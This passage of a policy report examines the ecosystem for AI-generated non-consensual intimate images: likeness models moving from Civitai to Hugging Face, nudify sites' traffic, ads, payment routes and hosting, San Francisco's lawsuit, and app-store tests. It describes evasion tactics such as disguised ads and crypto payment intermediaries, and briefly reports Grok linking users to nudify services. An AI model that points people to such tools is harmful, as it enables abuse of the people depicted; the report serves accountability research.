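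Payment firms were effective here because they could threaten the whole business without proving that any particular picture was abusive. A regulator would have had to do much more, and at the time neither American nor British law explicitly banned distributing such tools. But such broad pressure can also block legitimate uses. The deleted files included two of Vladimir Putin, which someone might well have wanted for satire, and the rule made no exception for people who had agreed to be depicted. Civitai said it was working on ways to verify consent that might let some likeness models return.

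404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that in July, Tensor.Art, a similar service under the same pressure, "temporarily" restricted models of celebrities and pornography. In October, Civitai (2025) relaunched its safe-for-work version as a standalone site with its own card payments and kept sexual content on the main site.

### Where the removed files went

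Civitai deleted at least 50,000 likeness models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, which relies on Wagner and Cetinic's data. That is well above the counts from the turn of the year, but users uploaded almost 2,400 celebrity models in December 2024 alone, and five more months at that rate would have brought the total to about 46,000.

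Users had started copying files in early May, when Civitai signalled that payment companies wanted changes. They copied faster after the ban because uploaders could still access their files for a short period. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, mostly under generic names that hid whom they depicted. That is at least a tenth of what Civitai had removed, and the true share may be much higher because the count includes only the copies that a reporter could trace.

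Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. A week later its head of communications told the news site Transformer that staff were "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and asked people to report examples. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that after its journalists sent a list of links, the company removed some of the models, left others up and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. One model, which made sexual images of a teenage-looking version of an actress, had been on the site for almost five months, since before Civitai's ban, so not every such model moved to Hugging Face because of the ban.

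Civitai's rules were part of the difficulty. They prohibit sexual content made without consent, but a likeness file may not count as such content on its own. Hawkins and colleagues quote a broader clause against publishing content without the consent of the people represented, and conclude that every likeness file of a real person probably breaks it. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly prohibited these files. Under either reading, the rules would have prohibited files with pornographic names, and Transformer found dozens of those on the site.

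By June 2026 the actress model was gone, as were some or all of the uploads from the accounts Transformer had flagged. But Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that a single user was hosting more than a dozen files for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. The company seems to have acted mainly on the links it received.

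Hugging Face could do more with little effort, at least against exact copies. Wagner and Cetinic have a list of the deleted models with each file's fingerprint. It could check uploads against such a list without working out what a file called "test model" produces. The check would miss altered copies and new models, but it would make re-uploading in bulk more work.

The 4chan study shows what was still in circulation early in 2026. Cui and colleagues followed links shared on the board and found 1,451 add-on models that their publishers described as sexual. Of these, 864 reproduced a particular person, almost always a famous woman. Nearly all the links led to one archive, and 63.0% of the models shared there had been deleted from their original host at least once but were still downloadable.

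People could still get hundreds of these files after the original host deleted them. The figure does not mean that 63% of deleted models survive, because Cui and colleagues counted only working links, which excluded any model that had disappeared everywhere. They conclude that sites should focus on stopping harmful models before publication.

### How much the ban could have reduced

Nobody has measured how many synthetic intimate images people made with Civitai's likeness files before and after the ban. The 4chan data allow a rough calculation for one board. Celebrity images, leaving out videos, made up about 31% of the synthetic items there. Suppose that each of them needed a likeness file from Civitai, and that the ban stopped every download from the site itself. If 80% of the people who could no longer get a file from Civitai found one elsewhere, the formula gives:

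reduction = 0.31 × 1 × (1 − 0.80) ≈ 6%

If only 40% found one, the reduction would be 19%. The 31% is high in that some makers will have edited a single photograph or trained their own file. But it may also be too low, because the researchers collected their data eight months after the ban, when any effect would already have reduced the celebrity share.

For this board, 80% is probably too optimistic, because its members share links to the archive. A casual visitor to Civitai, by contrast, now has to know that such files exist and look for them. Before the ban, someone browsing for anime art could come across a model of an actress, see how many people had downloaded it and try it on the spot. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, expected the ban to significantly hamper the production of non-consensual pornography, "at least temporarily", and for casual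 users the effect may well have lasted.

The ban should also matter more for people who became well known after May 2025, because no old model file of them exists to copy. Someone would have to train one, and the reward for doing so is smaller without Civitai's audience and leaderboard, but it takes only one willing person. Files of thousands of women were already public, and the ban came too late to recall the copies.

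### When one photograph is enough

A more basic objection is that likeness models are becoming unnecessary. Wan and similar tools need only one photograph of a person, while a likeness model needs about twenty clear ones, which are easy to find for a singer but not for most classmates or coworkers.

An experiment on Hugging Face supports this objection. The site lets users run models in the browser through small hosted apps called Spaces. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), Bouchaud and Semenzin of the European nonprofit AI Forensics set up image-editing Spaces that recorded each request and returned an error instead of a picture. In one week the Spaces received 1,081 different requests. A language model classified 73% as sexual, and 83% of those, or about 650, were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture. Only 3.6% of the requests concerned someone recognisable.

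The researchers could not rule out that some of the uploaded pictures showed invented people. They call the 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise the Spaces as sexual. That seems too confident, since people refused by other services may be especially likely to try an unfamiliar tool. But the low share of famous faces is hard to dismiss, and a ban on likeness models would not have protected the people who weren't famous.

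Likeness models still matter, because they can place someone in any scene without a suitable source photograph, and their victims include little-known influencers who don't have a film star's lawyers. The objection works better as a criticism of what Civitai chose to remove. Wagner and Cetinic found a general-purpose undressing add-on among the site's 30 most popular, with over 363,000 downloads in January 2025. A rule about real people does not cover such a file, because it contains nobody's likeness, but it is what someone with one photograph of a classmate needs to make a fake nude of them.

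Model-sharing sites could therefore protect private victims better by restricting tools for undressing people than by removing faces. Hugging Face could also check requests and images in Spaces, because these run on its own servers. Bouchaud and Semenzin gave the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a woman and a plain request to undress her, and seven did. They also reviewed the code of popular Spaces and found that only 3% checked the finished image and none checked the request or the uploaded photograph.

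The company has reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers but said that filtering prompts or outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Bouchaud told WIRED that the company could do this easily. Spaces contain code from many developers, so one filter for all of them would be difficult. Requiring a check only in image editors would be much easier, particularly as the few Spaces that have one mostly use the free filter that came with Stable Diffusion. In a letter of 30 July 2026, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the American Congress, Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company to explain the technical obstacles and to say how many of these tools it had found and removed.

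## Nudify websites: their traffic, advertising, hosting and payments

Nudify websites sell finished images to people who would never install a model or look for an add-on file. Because the operators do not want to refuse requests, pressure has to come from the courts or from the companies that send the sites visitors, keep them online and process their payments.

Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 easy-to-find sites as a customer would in July 2024, but without uploading any photographs. Nineteen specialised in undressing women, and nine offered to put the person in the photograph into a sexual scene. Ten said that the user needed that person's consent, three of them only in their terms of service, but none checked whether the user had it. A year later, according to Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video*, a growing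 number of services could also turn one photograph into a short explicit video.

Most sites let people try the tool before they pay. Eight of the 20 undressed a photograph for free, but blurred the result or covered it with a large watermark until the customer bought a plan. At the cheapest paid tier, a picture cost between 6 cents and a dollar, with an average of 31 cents. In its 2026 survey, ISD found sites offering one to five free pictures, then charging 10 to 50 cents each or $9.99 to $19.99 a month for a subscription. ISD says that growth has driven prices down, but the two ranges of per-picture prices overlap so much that any fall since 2024 must be modest.

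Eight of the 20 sites also paid commission to affiliates who brought them customers, at rates of 25% to 50% where they published a rate. One large service says it has paid its affiliates $2.6 million at rates of up to 40%, so the customers they referred would have spent at least $6.5 million. Patane, in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a 2026 report for Graphika, could not verify the claim. Five of the 20 sites sold other businesses access to their model, at prices from $20 to $299, so a newcomer can open a nudify website without their own model.

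### Counting the visitors

ISD found 181 sites in March 2026 that would make sexual images or videos from an uploaded photograph of a real person. Between December and March, the sites together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month, and the largest had more than 9 million. Earlier counts differ widely. San Francisco's city attorney, who sued the operators of 16 sites in 2024, found that those sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports just over 10 million visits in a month to ten leading sites.

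| Who counted | Period | Sites | Unit | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika, as cited by ISD | One month in 2023 | 34 | Unique visitors | 24 million |
| San Francisco, as reported by the Los Angeles Times | January to June 2024 | 16 | Visits | About 33 million |
| Indicator | October 2025 | 10 | Visits | Over 10 million |
| ISD, full list | December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | Unique visitors | 40.1 million |
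| ISD, ten largest | December 2025 to February 2026 | 10 | Visits | About 54 million |

Someone who opens a site five times in a month makes five visits but counts as one unique visitor. Someone who tries three sites probably counts three times in the totals for unique visitors, so ISD's figure does not mean 40 million people. Analytics firms estimate all such numbers, because the operators do not publish their logs.

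The choice of sites matters even more. ISD also counted face-swap sites and general-purpose editing tools that lacked safeguards, and some people visited these for innocent reasons. This probably explains why ISD's ten largest sites had about five times as many visits as Indicator's ten, since a real fivefold increase between October and the winter is hard to believe. The difference in site selection also makes the rise from Graphika's 24 million to ISD's 40.1 million weak evidence of growth, although the number of sites has clearly gone up.

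Indicator's figures are better for following the trend because they cover a fixed group of sites. Visits to the ten sites it tracks rose by 4% in the six months to October 2025, while traffic to one prominent site more than doubled, to 1.98 million visits. If that site is one of the ten, as seems likely, it gained about a million visits while the group gained about 400,000, so the other nine must have lost roughly 600,000 in total. Customers seem to move easily between sites.

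None of these counts shows how many pictures the sites made. Some visitors leave without uploading anything, and others make hundreds.

The operators show little concern for the law where their customers live. British law has required proper age checks on pornographic sites since July 2025. Of the 163 sites that ISD could open from Britain in April 2026, two verified that users were adults, 61 only had a button for users to confirm their age, and 100 had no age check.

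### How visitors arrive

The ten largest sites on ISD's list had 161 million visits in three months, from these sources:

| Source | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| Display advertising | 4.4 million | 2.7% |

A direct visit is one for which the analytics firm sees no earlier page. The visitor may have typed the address, used a bookmark or tapped a link in a private message. Many are presumably returning customers who first learned of the site somewhere else, so the table shows how people reached the site on each visit, which can differ a lot from how they discovered it.

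Search companies have the clearest opportunity to act. ISD searched for common nudify terms on Google, Bing and Yahoo, and all three returned links to nudify tools on the first page. Many results were articles listing the "best" apps, including one on a crochet website. Some of the visits that nudify sites receive through links on other websites come from these articles, so search companies may influence up to 41% of the sites' traffic.

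Affiliates work hard for these rankings. Between August and October 2025, Patane found advertisements for nudify and other sexual AI services in PDF files planted on dozens of university and government websites, including Harvard Business School's. Google ranked the files well, probably because it trusts those sites. Patane also found 54 public conversations on the AI platform Blackbox.ai in which users asked for articles that were "ready to rank on Google". Several of the requests came within minutes of one another. Twenty-two of the conversations promoted the same nudify service.

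Chatbots are a less reliable way to find the sites. ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI, Copilot and DeepSeek all refused when ISD asked for a list of nudify apps. But on X, Patane saw Grok name and link to such services when users asked which app had made a particular picture. One user asked Grok this under a British government post about banning the tools.

Among social networks, YouTube sent the most visitors to the ten sites (1.82 million), followed by X (1.3 million) and Reddit (691,000). YouTube's rules prohibit links to sexually explicit sites, but ISD easily found videos promoting nudify tools and offering discount codes. On TikTok, some users said a service gave them free credits for every video they posted about it.

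The volume of promotion is a poor measure of its effect. Patane traced about 45,000 accounts on X, very likely automated, that posted more than 74,000 advertisements for one service in eleven months. The busiest of those accounts got almost no response. In ISD's wider sample from X, promotional posts with video averaged 891 likes, replies and other reactions, compared with 21 for text-only posts. Removing a few popular videos may therefore matter more than deleting thousands of spam accounts.

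The messaging app Telegram accounts for only 4% of the visits from social media, but this understates its importance because many customers never leave the app. ISD counted at least 36 Telegram bots that undress people in photos within a chat, and two channels, each with about 74,000 members, for sharing the results. A WIRED investigation in 2024 found that Telegram seemed to remove such bots only when journalists pointed them out. Replacements appear quickly, and some bots send customers advance instructions on where to go if Telegram deletes the bot.

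### Advertising on Facebook and Instagram

Meta, which owns both networks, prohibits ads for nudify tools and announced in June 2025 that it was building new technology to detect them. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* counted more than 25,000 of these ads in 2025. In a later audit, Indicator found at least 11,336 that had run since February 2026. Meta had eventually removed 85.7% of them, but not the other 1,616.

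The removal rate does not account for how long each advertisement ran. If Meta removes an advertisement the day after its paid three-day run ends, the audit counts the removal as a success, even though everyone the advertiser paid to reach has already seen it. Indicator says the advertisements in its sample reached millions of users.

Meta told Indicator that criminals were adapting their tactics to get around moderation, and that it would review the advertisements in the sample. Patane gives some support to this defence, describing advertisers who replaced words like "undress" with vague ones like "spicy", partly covered the pictures, and used harmless-looking web addresses that forwarded people to the real service. In some cases, the code of the linked page was written to hide it from automated checks.

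But 5,909 of the 11,336 advertisements, or 52%, promoted web domains or came from publishers that Indicator had already documented and reported to Meta. Checking advertisements against a list of known names would have caught these before they ran, and would have cost Meta very little. Some advertisers would have come back under new names, so the list would have cut the total by less than 52%.

Katie Paul, who directs the research group Tech Transparency Project, argues that Meta could stop nudify advertisements before publication but would lose money. She also says that many seem to get through because they come from Chinese resellers who bring Meta billions in revenue. In July 2026 her group traced thousands of nudify advertisements to one of Meta's largest Chinese partners, although Indicator could link only about 40 in its own sample to that company, based on similar names. A few thousand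 such advertisements are worth little to Meta, so it seems more likely that the company is reluctant to impose strict checks on valuable resellers than that it wants to keep nudify advertisers.

It is unclear how much traffic Meta could cut off. Facebook and Instagram together sent 855,000 visits to ISD's ten largest sites, or 0.5% of the total. This is probably an undercount, because someone who clicks an advertisement and passes through a forwarding page may count as a visit from another website, and any later visits will count as direct. Some of the advertisements may also do less harm than they appear to, as Indicator found a number that seemed to lead to scams that sought payment but did not deliver the promised nudes.

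### From the payment button to the operator

To accept card payments, an online shop needs a merchant account with a bank or payment firm, which is supposed to check what the business sells. That firm passes each sale through the card network to the customer's bank. Visa and Mastercard set the rules for the firms involved and can make them drop a merchant.

ISD's software searched the 181 sites for the names, logos and code of payment companies. It detected Square on 39 sites, Stripe on 27, PayPal on 20, Visa on 19 and Mastercard on 14. None of these detections confirms that a site has a merchant account. Of the 27 Stripe detections, 25 were mentions in page content and only two were Stripe code, which would be better evidence of an account. "Square" is also an ordinary word for a picture format, so some of the 39 sites may have nothing to do with the payment company. ISD says it has no evidence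 that the mainstream companies know about this use of their services.

To find out what happens after a customer clicks, ISD examined 28 of the sites by hand and followed the payments as far as the processor. Some card buttons led to a sale of cryptocurrency. In outline, the money then moves like this:

1. The customer chooses to pay by card and sees a familiar checkout page.
2. An intermediary charges the card and converts the payment into cryptocurrency.
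3. The cryptocurrency goes to the operator of the nudify site, which credits the customer's account.

A card network may carry a payment to a nudify site that has no merchant account, because the payment goes through an intermediary. The customer's bank probably sees a purchase of cryptocurrency, which is lawful and common. The intermediary is best placed to stop the sale, since it deals with both the customer and the site. In 2025, Indicator found sites that took card payments through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, sometimes with another firm in between.

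Other customers pay in cryptocurrency from the start. ISD's software found references to it on only 24 of the 181 sites (13%), whereas Gibson and colleagues, who checked each site by hand, found it on 17 of 20. The gap may partly reflect the different samples, but ISD notes that its software misses wallet addresses that a site creates afresh for each sale. Automated surveys are therefore likely to overstate the role of cards and understate that of cryptocurrency. Four of the 17 sites offered a discount of 10% to 20% for paying in cryptocurrency, which suggests that some customers are reluctant to use it. Losing card payments therefore probably reduces an operator's sales.

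Telegram Stars are an easier way for most people to pay. Customers can buy Stars, a currency inside the Telegram app, through Apple's or Google's app store and then spend them on a nudify bot without giving it their card details. Most of the bots ISD looked at accepted Stars, as did at least four of the 28 websites. Apple and Google both prohibit apps that make non-consensual nudes, yet they process purchases of the Stars used to pay for such images. They may be unable to see how customers spend them. Telegram runs both the currency and the platform the bots use, so it could block these payments without affecting others.

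One site with more than a million visits a month also collects payments through private individuals. Customers send money to a "dealer" through a personal payment app such as Venmo, Cash App or Revolut, and the dealer forwards it, presumably after taking a cut. On the app, each transfer looks like one person paying another. The operators recruited dealers through a public online form, promising them $1,000 to $5,000 a month. The arrangement is fragile because the dealers use accounts in their own names, so the police could find them far more easily than the operators.

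Payment pressure has not closed these businesses, but it has pushed some of them towards payment methods that are slower, riskier or less familiar to customers. The free pictures are often blurred, so a teenager who cannot pay may never get a convincing image. Stars remove much of the difficulty of paying, so action against card payments alone will achieve less than it would have a few years ago.

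### The attorneys general and the Pornhub precedent

In August 2025, the attorneys general of 47 US states and territories wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay (State Attorneys General, 2025). They asked what the companies did to withdraw payment services from sellers of synthetic NCII and the tools for making it. They also asked the companies to commit to doing more, and in particular wanted them to search for such sellers themselves instead of waiting for a complaint.

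The attorneys general pointed out that sellers display the companies' logos. ISD's work shows that a logo is weak evidence that a company handles a seller's payments. It is equally weak evidence of how the companies responded. ISD still found their names on dozens of sites seven months later, but an operator can leave a logo up long after losing its account with the company. Investigators could get better evidence by attempting purchases on a fixed list of sites every few months and recording which firm, if any, charges the card.

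The attorneys general cited as a precedent Mastercard's decision in December 2020 to stop processing payments on Pornhub, following a New York Times column about sexual videos of children on the site. According to *Court: Visa Must Face Claims of Monetizing CSAM* (McGrady, 2026), an article in the adult-industry publication AVN, the column led to a thorough reorganisation of Pornhub's parent company. Gibson and colleagues say that Pornhub staff now review every upload, and they suggest this as a model for other services.

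Pornhub could change because most of its business did not depend on the illegal videos. Most of Civitai's business likewise did not depend on its likeness models, which it gave up in the hope of finding a new card processor. The only condition worth imposing on a nudify website would end its business, so payment companies can reduce these sites' income but are unlikely to reform them.

The Pornhub case may still change how payment companies behave. Serena Fleites, who was in her early teens when she became a victim, sued Pornhub's owners and Visa in 2021. On 9 July 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Visa must face the claim that it knew it was profiting from CSAM on the site. The ruling does not establish that the claim is true. Law360's *Visa Can't Escape Claims It Helped Monetize Child Porn* reports that the judge dismissed the claims against hedge funds that had lent money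 to the parent company.

If Visa loses, payment companies will have a strong reason to act on warnings, and the August 2025 letter is a written warning. But the claim against Visa concerns payments to a large, well-known merchant. A victim of a nudify site that sells through a cryptocurrency intermediary would find it harder to show that the card network knew what the money was for.

### Who keeps the sites online

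Most nudify sites depend on a few large internet companies. Cloudflare relays traffic between visitors and the servers of 104 of the 181 domains, absorbing attacks and hiding the servers' locations. Vercel hosts another 28 sites, and Namecheap registered 65 of the domain names. Customers could log in with Google on 53 of the 85 sites that Indicator examined in 2025.

Google also issued the security certificates for 58% of ISD's domains. These are probably mostly the same sites that use Cloudflare, which obtains certificates for its customers automatically, often from Google. Revoking the certificates might not shut the sites down, because a site that lost its certificate could get a free one from another issuer.

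There are also fewer operators than sites. Among the 28 sites it examined closely, ISD found at least 12 groups of domains that each seemed to share an operator, mainly because the domains used an identical icon. Shared email addresses and terms of service confirmed some of the links. Ten domains share one address at Vercel, but this is weaker evidence because Vercel gives the same address to many unrelated customers. An identical icon may also mean that one business is reselling another's service, which five of the sites in the 2024 audit allowed.

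Finding the owner is often difficult. The owner's name is hidden in the registration records for 80% of the domains. ISD identified 14 companies, none of them registered solely in a country with transparent ownership rules. One of the busiest services is registered in both England and Belize, and its addresses include a private home in Norwich. Its terms of service specify Estonian law, and one company collects the money while another provides the service.

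This concentration would let Cloudflare, Vercel or Namecheap disrupt many sites in a day, but the effect may not last. When Cloudflare drops a site, the site's own server keeps running, and the operator can connect it to the internet through another company. When a registrar suspends a domain name, the operator can buy a new one and point customers to it from Telegram. ISD notes that the sites run on modern software that operators can move quickly.

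The formula for comparing controls shows how much depends on persistence. As an invented example, suppose that Cloudflare dropped all 104 sites, that they received 58% of the traffic, and that each was back after three days. If nobody used another site in the meantime, the reduction over a year would be:

0.58 × (3 / 365) ≈ 0.5%

If the sites lost their service again every month, and took three days to recover each time, the reduction would be:

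0.58 × (3 / 30) ≈ 6%

If half of the disappointed customers went to a site that was still working, this would fall to 3%. The calculation leaves out operators who would give up after the fourth or fifth move, and customers who would lose the credits they had paid for and hesitate to buy more. Those effects could be larger than that of the downtime. But they would appear only if several companies acted together and kept going, because a company that acts alone mostly sends the sites to its competitors.

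### Should payment and hosting companies judge content?

Many people who dislike nudify sites are uneasy about asking Visa or Cloudflare to stop serving them. A few companies handle most card payments and a large part of web traffic, and a business they drop may have no court to appeal to. These companies also have little reason to draw careful distinctions, as Civitai's dispute with its card processor showed. Pressure from 47 prosecutors makes the problem worse, because officials who could not lawfully ban some kinds of sexual expression might get private companies to do it for them.

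The attorneys general seem to have been aware of this. They opened their letter by affirming respect for the companies' First Amendment rights and framed what followed as a request. A company that has to deal with them on other matters may still find it hard to refuse.

Even legislators have trouble writing a narrow rule against nudify tools. On the blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) criticises a Minnesota law because it counts the inner thigh as an intimate part and applies even when the person pictured has consented. A card company could write an equally broad rule without having to defend it in court.

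Gibson and colleagues accept that nudify tools may have legitimate uses, and argue that companies should act only against abusive sites. They suggest identifying these by how a site describes and advertises itself, and by how often people use it for abuse. Most nudify sites are easy to judge this way. A site that promises to undress your girlfriend, for example, is clearly advertising abuse. A service for consenting adults could check identity documents and match the customer's face to the uploaded photograph, much as some adult platforms already check their performers. But this would create a database of identity documents linked to sexual images, which could do serious harm if anyone stole it.

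A workable rule for payment companies would be to refuse any service that makes sexual images from uploaded photographs without verifying consent. This would not affect generators that only produce imaginary people. The rule would be harder to apply to the general image editors on ISD's list, which do not advertise undressing and have many ordinary customers. For those, demanding safeguards makes more sense than cutting them off immediately.

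The child-safety group Thorn and other organisations went further in February 2026 and called for a complete ban on nudify tools, arguing that "this functionality serves no good purpose" (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). Another answer to the objection is to let a court rule first that a particular site is unlawful, so that the registrar or payment firm doesn't have to make that judgment itself.

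### San Francisco's lawsuit

David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the operators of nudify sites in August 2024, after two of his lawyers read about girls whose classmates had made fake nudes of them. Victims can rarely sue a site themselves because, as Chiu's deputy told the Los Angeles Times, the pictures usually carry nothing that would identify the site that made them. The city, suing on behalf of the people of California, did not have to connect a site to a particular victim. It alleged that the operators broke state and federal laws on deepfake, revenge and child pornography, and thereby also broke the state's unfair competition law.

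Investigators first had to identify the operators. They traced the first ten sites partly by contacting the search and payment companies that dealt with them, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*. In March 2025 the city added newly identified defendants to the suit. Some domain registrars also helped take sites down, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025).

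The first judgment came on 30 May 2025. Briver LLC, which the city accused of running two of the sites, agreed to pay $100,000 and never to operate such a site again. The 16 sites in the original suit averaged about 2.1 million visits a month each. If one visit in 200 led to a $9.99 purchase, an average site would earn about $104,000 a month. The penalty may therefore have equalled no more than a few weeks' sales, and the permanent ban is likely to matter more to the company.

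Richard Tang, another defendant, at first refused to stop, arguing that his tool was protected speech and that he was covered by Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for their users' content, according to Particle.news' *San Francisco Wins Settlement in AI Deepfake Porn Lawsuit*. He later settled as well. Legal experts quoted in the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) expected the litigation to raise wider First Amendment questions, but a settlement does not resolve them.

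By February 2026, the city had served eight defendants and was still trying to serve another. It expected default judgments, which a court issues when a defendant does not respond, against at least three companies. Two of them have the legal form of an Estonian company. Collecting money from them may be difficult, but the city could show the judgments to American registrars and hosting companies and ask them to act.

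Chiu told Mantzarlis that 11 of the websites had shut down, "at least in California". A site that blocks visitors from California can still make a fake nude image of a Californian for a customer in Texas. Neither the city nor Indicator has said how many of the 11 have shut down everywhere.

The traffic that Indicator tracks did not visibly fall after the closures. Ten sites were offline or blocked in California by June 2025, but visits to Indicator's ten leading sites were 4% higher that October than six months earlier. The lawsuit may still have had an effect, since traffic might have grown faster without it. Indicator's list may also consist largely of sites that survived the closures, some of which may have gained customers from the sites that closed. Measuring the effect properly would require following the closed sites' visitors and comparing visits from California with visits from states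 where the same sites stayed open.

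## App stores: Apple and Google as gatekeepers

Anyone can set up a nudify website, but Apple or Google must review and approve an app before it appears in their stores. Card networks and hosting companies rarely inspect a product before it goes on sale. Apple and Google can also remove an app at any time, and they take up to 30% of what customers pay inside it.

At the start of 2026, Apple and Google both had rules that should have kept nudify tools out of their app stores. Google prohibited apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even as a prank. Apple had no rule specific to undressing, but it prohibited "overtly sexual or pornographic material".

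### What the searches turned up

In January, the research group Tech Transparency Project searched Apple's App Store and Google Play for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the top results, along with apps from a list that the broadcaster CNBC supplied. The group's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* reports 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in the App Store that could show a clothed woman naked, partly naked or in a bikini. These were 64 different apps, since 38 were in both stores. The testers used only free features and AI-generated photographs of fictional women. If an app had no free features, they judged it by the templates on its home screen, so they counted some of the 64 based only on what the apps advertised.

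The group gave both companies its list, and CNBC asked them for comment. Apple then removed 28 apps by its own count, or 27 by the group's, and Google removed 31. The removals, which covered more than half of the apps found in each store, followed these inquiries rather than any change in the apps.

The Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, published in April, tested the stores more systematically. It used new accounts to search for seven terms: "nudify", "undress", "deepfake", "deepnude", "adult AI", "face swap" and "AI NSFW". It then tried the first ten apps for each term. Of the 46 different apps from Apple's store, 18 could digitally undress women, as could 20 of the 49 from Google's. Both shares are about 40%, but most of the searches were for such apps, so the figures don't measure how common this capability is among photo apps in general.

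The stores also promoted some of these apps. In three of the seven searches, Apple's top result was an advertisement for an app that could make nude images. Apple sells and places those advertisements itself. For two of the search terms, Google showed a carousel of dozens of sponsored apps, many openly pornographic, including one with instructions for uploading "a photo of a real person" and having the clothes removed. Search suggestions led to nine more nudify apps in Apple's store and two in Google's. After the group and Bloomberg News shared the findings, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven.

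For its third test, in October, the Tech Transparency Project set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two in each store, with parental controls on for one of each pair. Its report *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access* (2026) says that all four accounts could download dozens of nudify apps. Both stores base age ratings on developers' own descriptions of their apps, so parental controls that use those ratings will let through an app whose developer has described it falsely.

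| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search terms | "Nudify", "undress" and similar, plus CNBC's list | 7 | 14 |
| Results tested for each term | Not fixed | First 10 | First 15 |
| Nudify apps found | 64 | 18 (Apple), 20 (Google), plus those from search suggestions | 135 |
| Lifetime downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Lifetime revenue | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |

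### Why the download totals mislead

The download and revenue totals are estimates from the company AppMagic. In nine months, total downloads rose almost eightfold and revenue rose 33-fold, but the change in search terms explains this far better than growth in nudify apps does. In October the group added general phrases such as "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", which lead to some of the most popular apps in the stores. The average app on the January list had 11 million downloads, compared with 41 million on the October list.

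An app's lifetime download total gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of abusive images made with it. The total includes downloads from before the app had any AI features. Most people who install a general photo editor want it for ordinary edits, such as removing a stranger from a holiday picture. The few who want to make fake nudes of a classmate may make one image or several hundred.

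A single face-swap app, with over 100 million installs on Android alone, would make up more than a fifth of the April total. The Tech Transparency Project calls it a nudify app but did not test it, because it had no free features, and pointed instead to its templates with bikinis and Playboy covers. The developer's lawyer says that Google investigated the app after the January report and found that it complied with all policies. When academics later tested it with nude pictures, it blocked three of their four attempts. The faulty safeguard is a real problem, but hardly any of the 100 million installs can have been for making synthetic NCII.

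The revenue figures have the same weakness. If the $117 million in the January report is what customers paid, the stores' share was at most about $35 million over the apps' lifetime, and much of that came from innocent use. This income is small for companies the size of Apple and Google, so it probably does not explain why they have not been more vigilant, although the Tech Transparency Project suggests it might. The cost of checking many thousands of ordinary photo apps seems a more plausible reason.

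### Testing face-swap apps by hand

Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) give a better measure of how many ordinary apps lack a safeguard in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*. They searched both stores for "face swap" and collected 420 apps. They wanted apps that let a user upload two pictures of their choice and put the face from one onto the body in the other, since someone targeting a particular person needs that feature. They excluded 265 apps. Eighty-two had no face-swap feature, 50 offered only the developer's templates, and 43 had disappeared from the stores before testing began. Most of the others crashed or worked only with video or live camera footage.

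The researchers tested the remaining 155 by hand with four pairs of pictures. Each pair had a clothed person and a nude body, and the pairs covered a light-skinned man and woman and a dark-skinned man and woman.

| Result | Apple | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a nude swap with all four pairs | 68 | 41 | 109 |
| Made one with some pairs but not others | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Blocked all four | 10 | 20 | 30 |
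| Apps tested | 85 | 70 | 155 |

So 70% of the apps had no working safeguard against nudity. The stores contain more than 109 unsafe apps, because the researchers used a single search term and left out apps that only swap faces in video. Some apps may also detect AI-generated pictures and treat them differently from real photographs, which could have shifted the results either way.

Of the 16 apps with an unreliable safeguard, eight failed only on pictures of people with dark skin and three only on pictures of people with light skin. Earlier research has found that nudity detectors work less well on some skin tones, so the difference may be a real bias. But the study used only one pair of pictures for each type of person, and a detector may have missed a picture because of its lighting or pose.

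The researchers had to test the apps without creating non-consensual intimate images themselves. They rejected openly licensed nude photographs, because someone who lets others reuse a picture has not agreed to have their body combined with another person's face. They also considered paying models or sex workers, but an expert warned that people short of money might accept despite misgivings, and nobody could control what an app's developer would do with the uploaded pictures. Instead, they generated the clothed people with an image model and took the nude bodies from a website for AI-made pornography. They planned reverse image searches to check that no picture showed a recognisable person, used only eight images, and promised to delete everything afterwards.

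This method harms no identifiable individual, but the researchers acknowledge that it still raises ethical concerns. A model that can draw nudity has probably learned from explicit pictures scraped from the web, some of which may have been abusive. The researchers also spent $1,057 on subscriptions, part of which went to developers of unsafe apps. They plan to give the same amount to the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a helpline for victims.

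### Ordinary apps with a dangerous use

The store descriptions of the 155 apps advertised funny pictures, film scenes and new hairstyles, and none advertised making nude images. Google's rule against apps that claim to undress people does not cover apps that make no such claim, and a reviewer who reads only the description will find nothing wrong.

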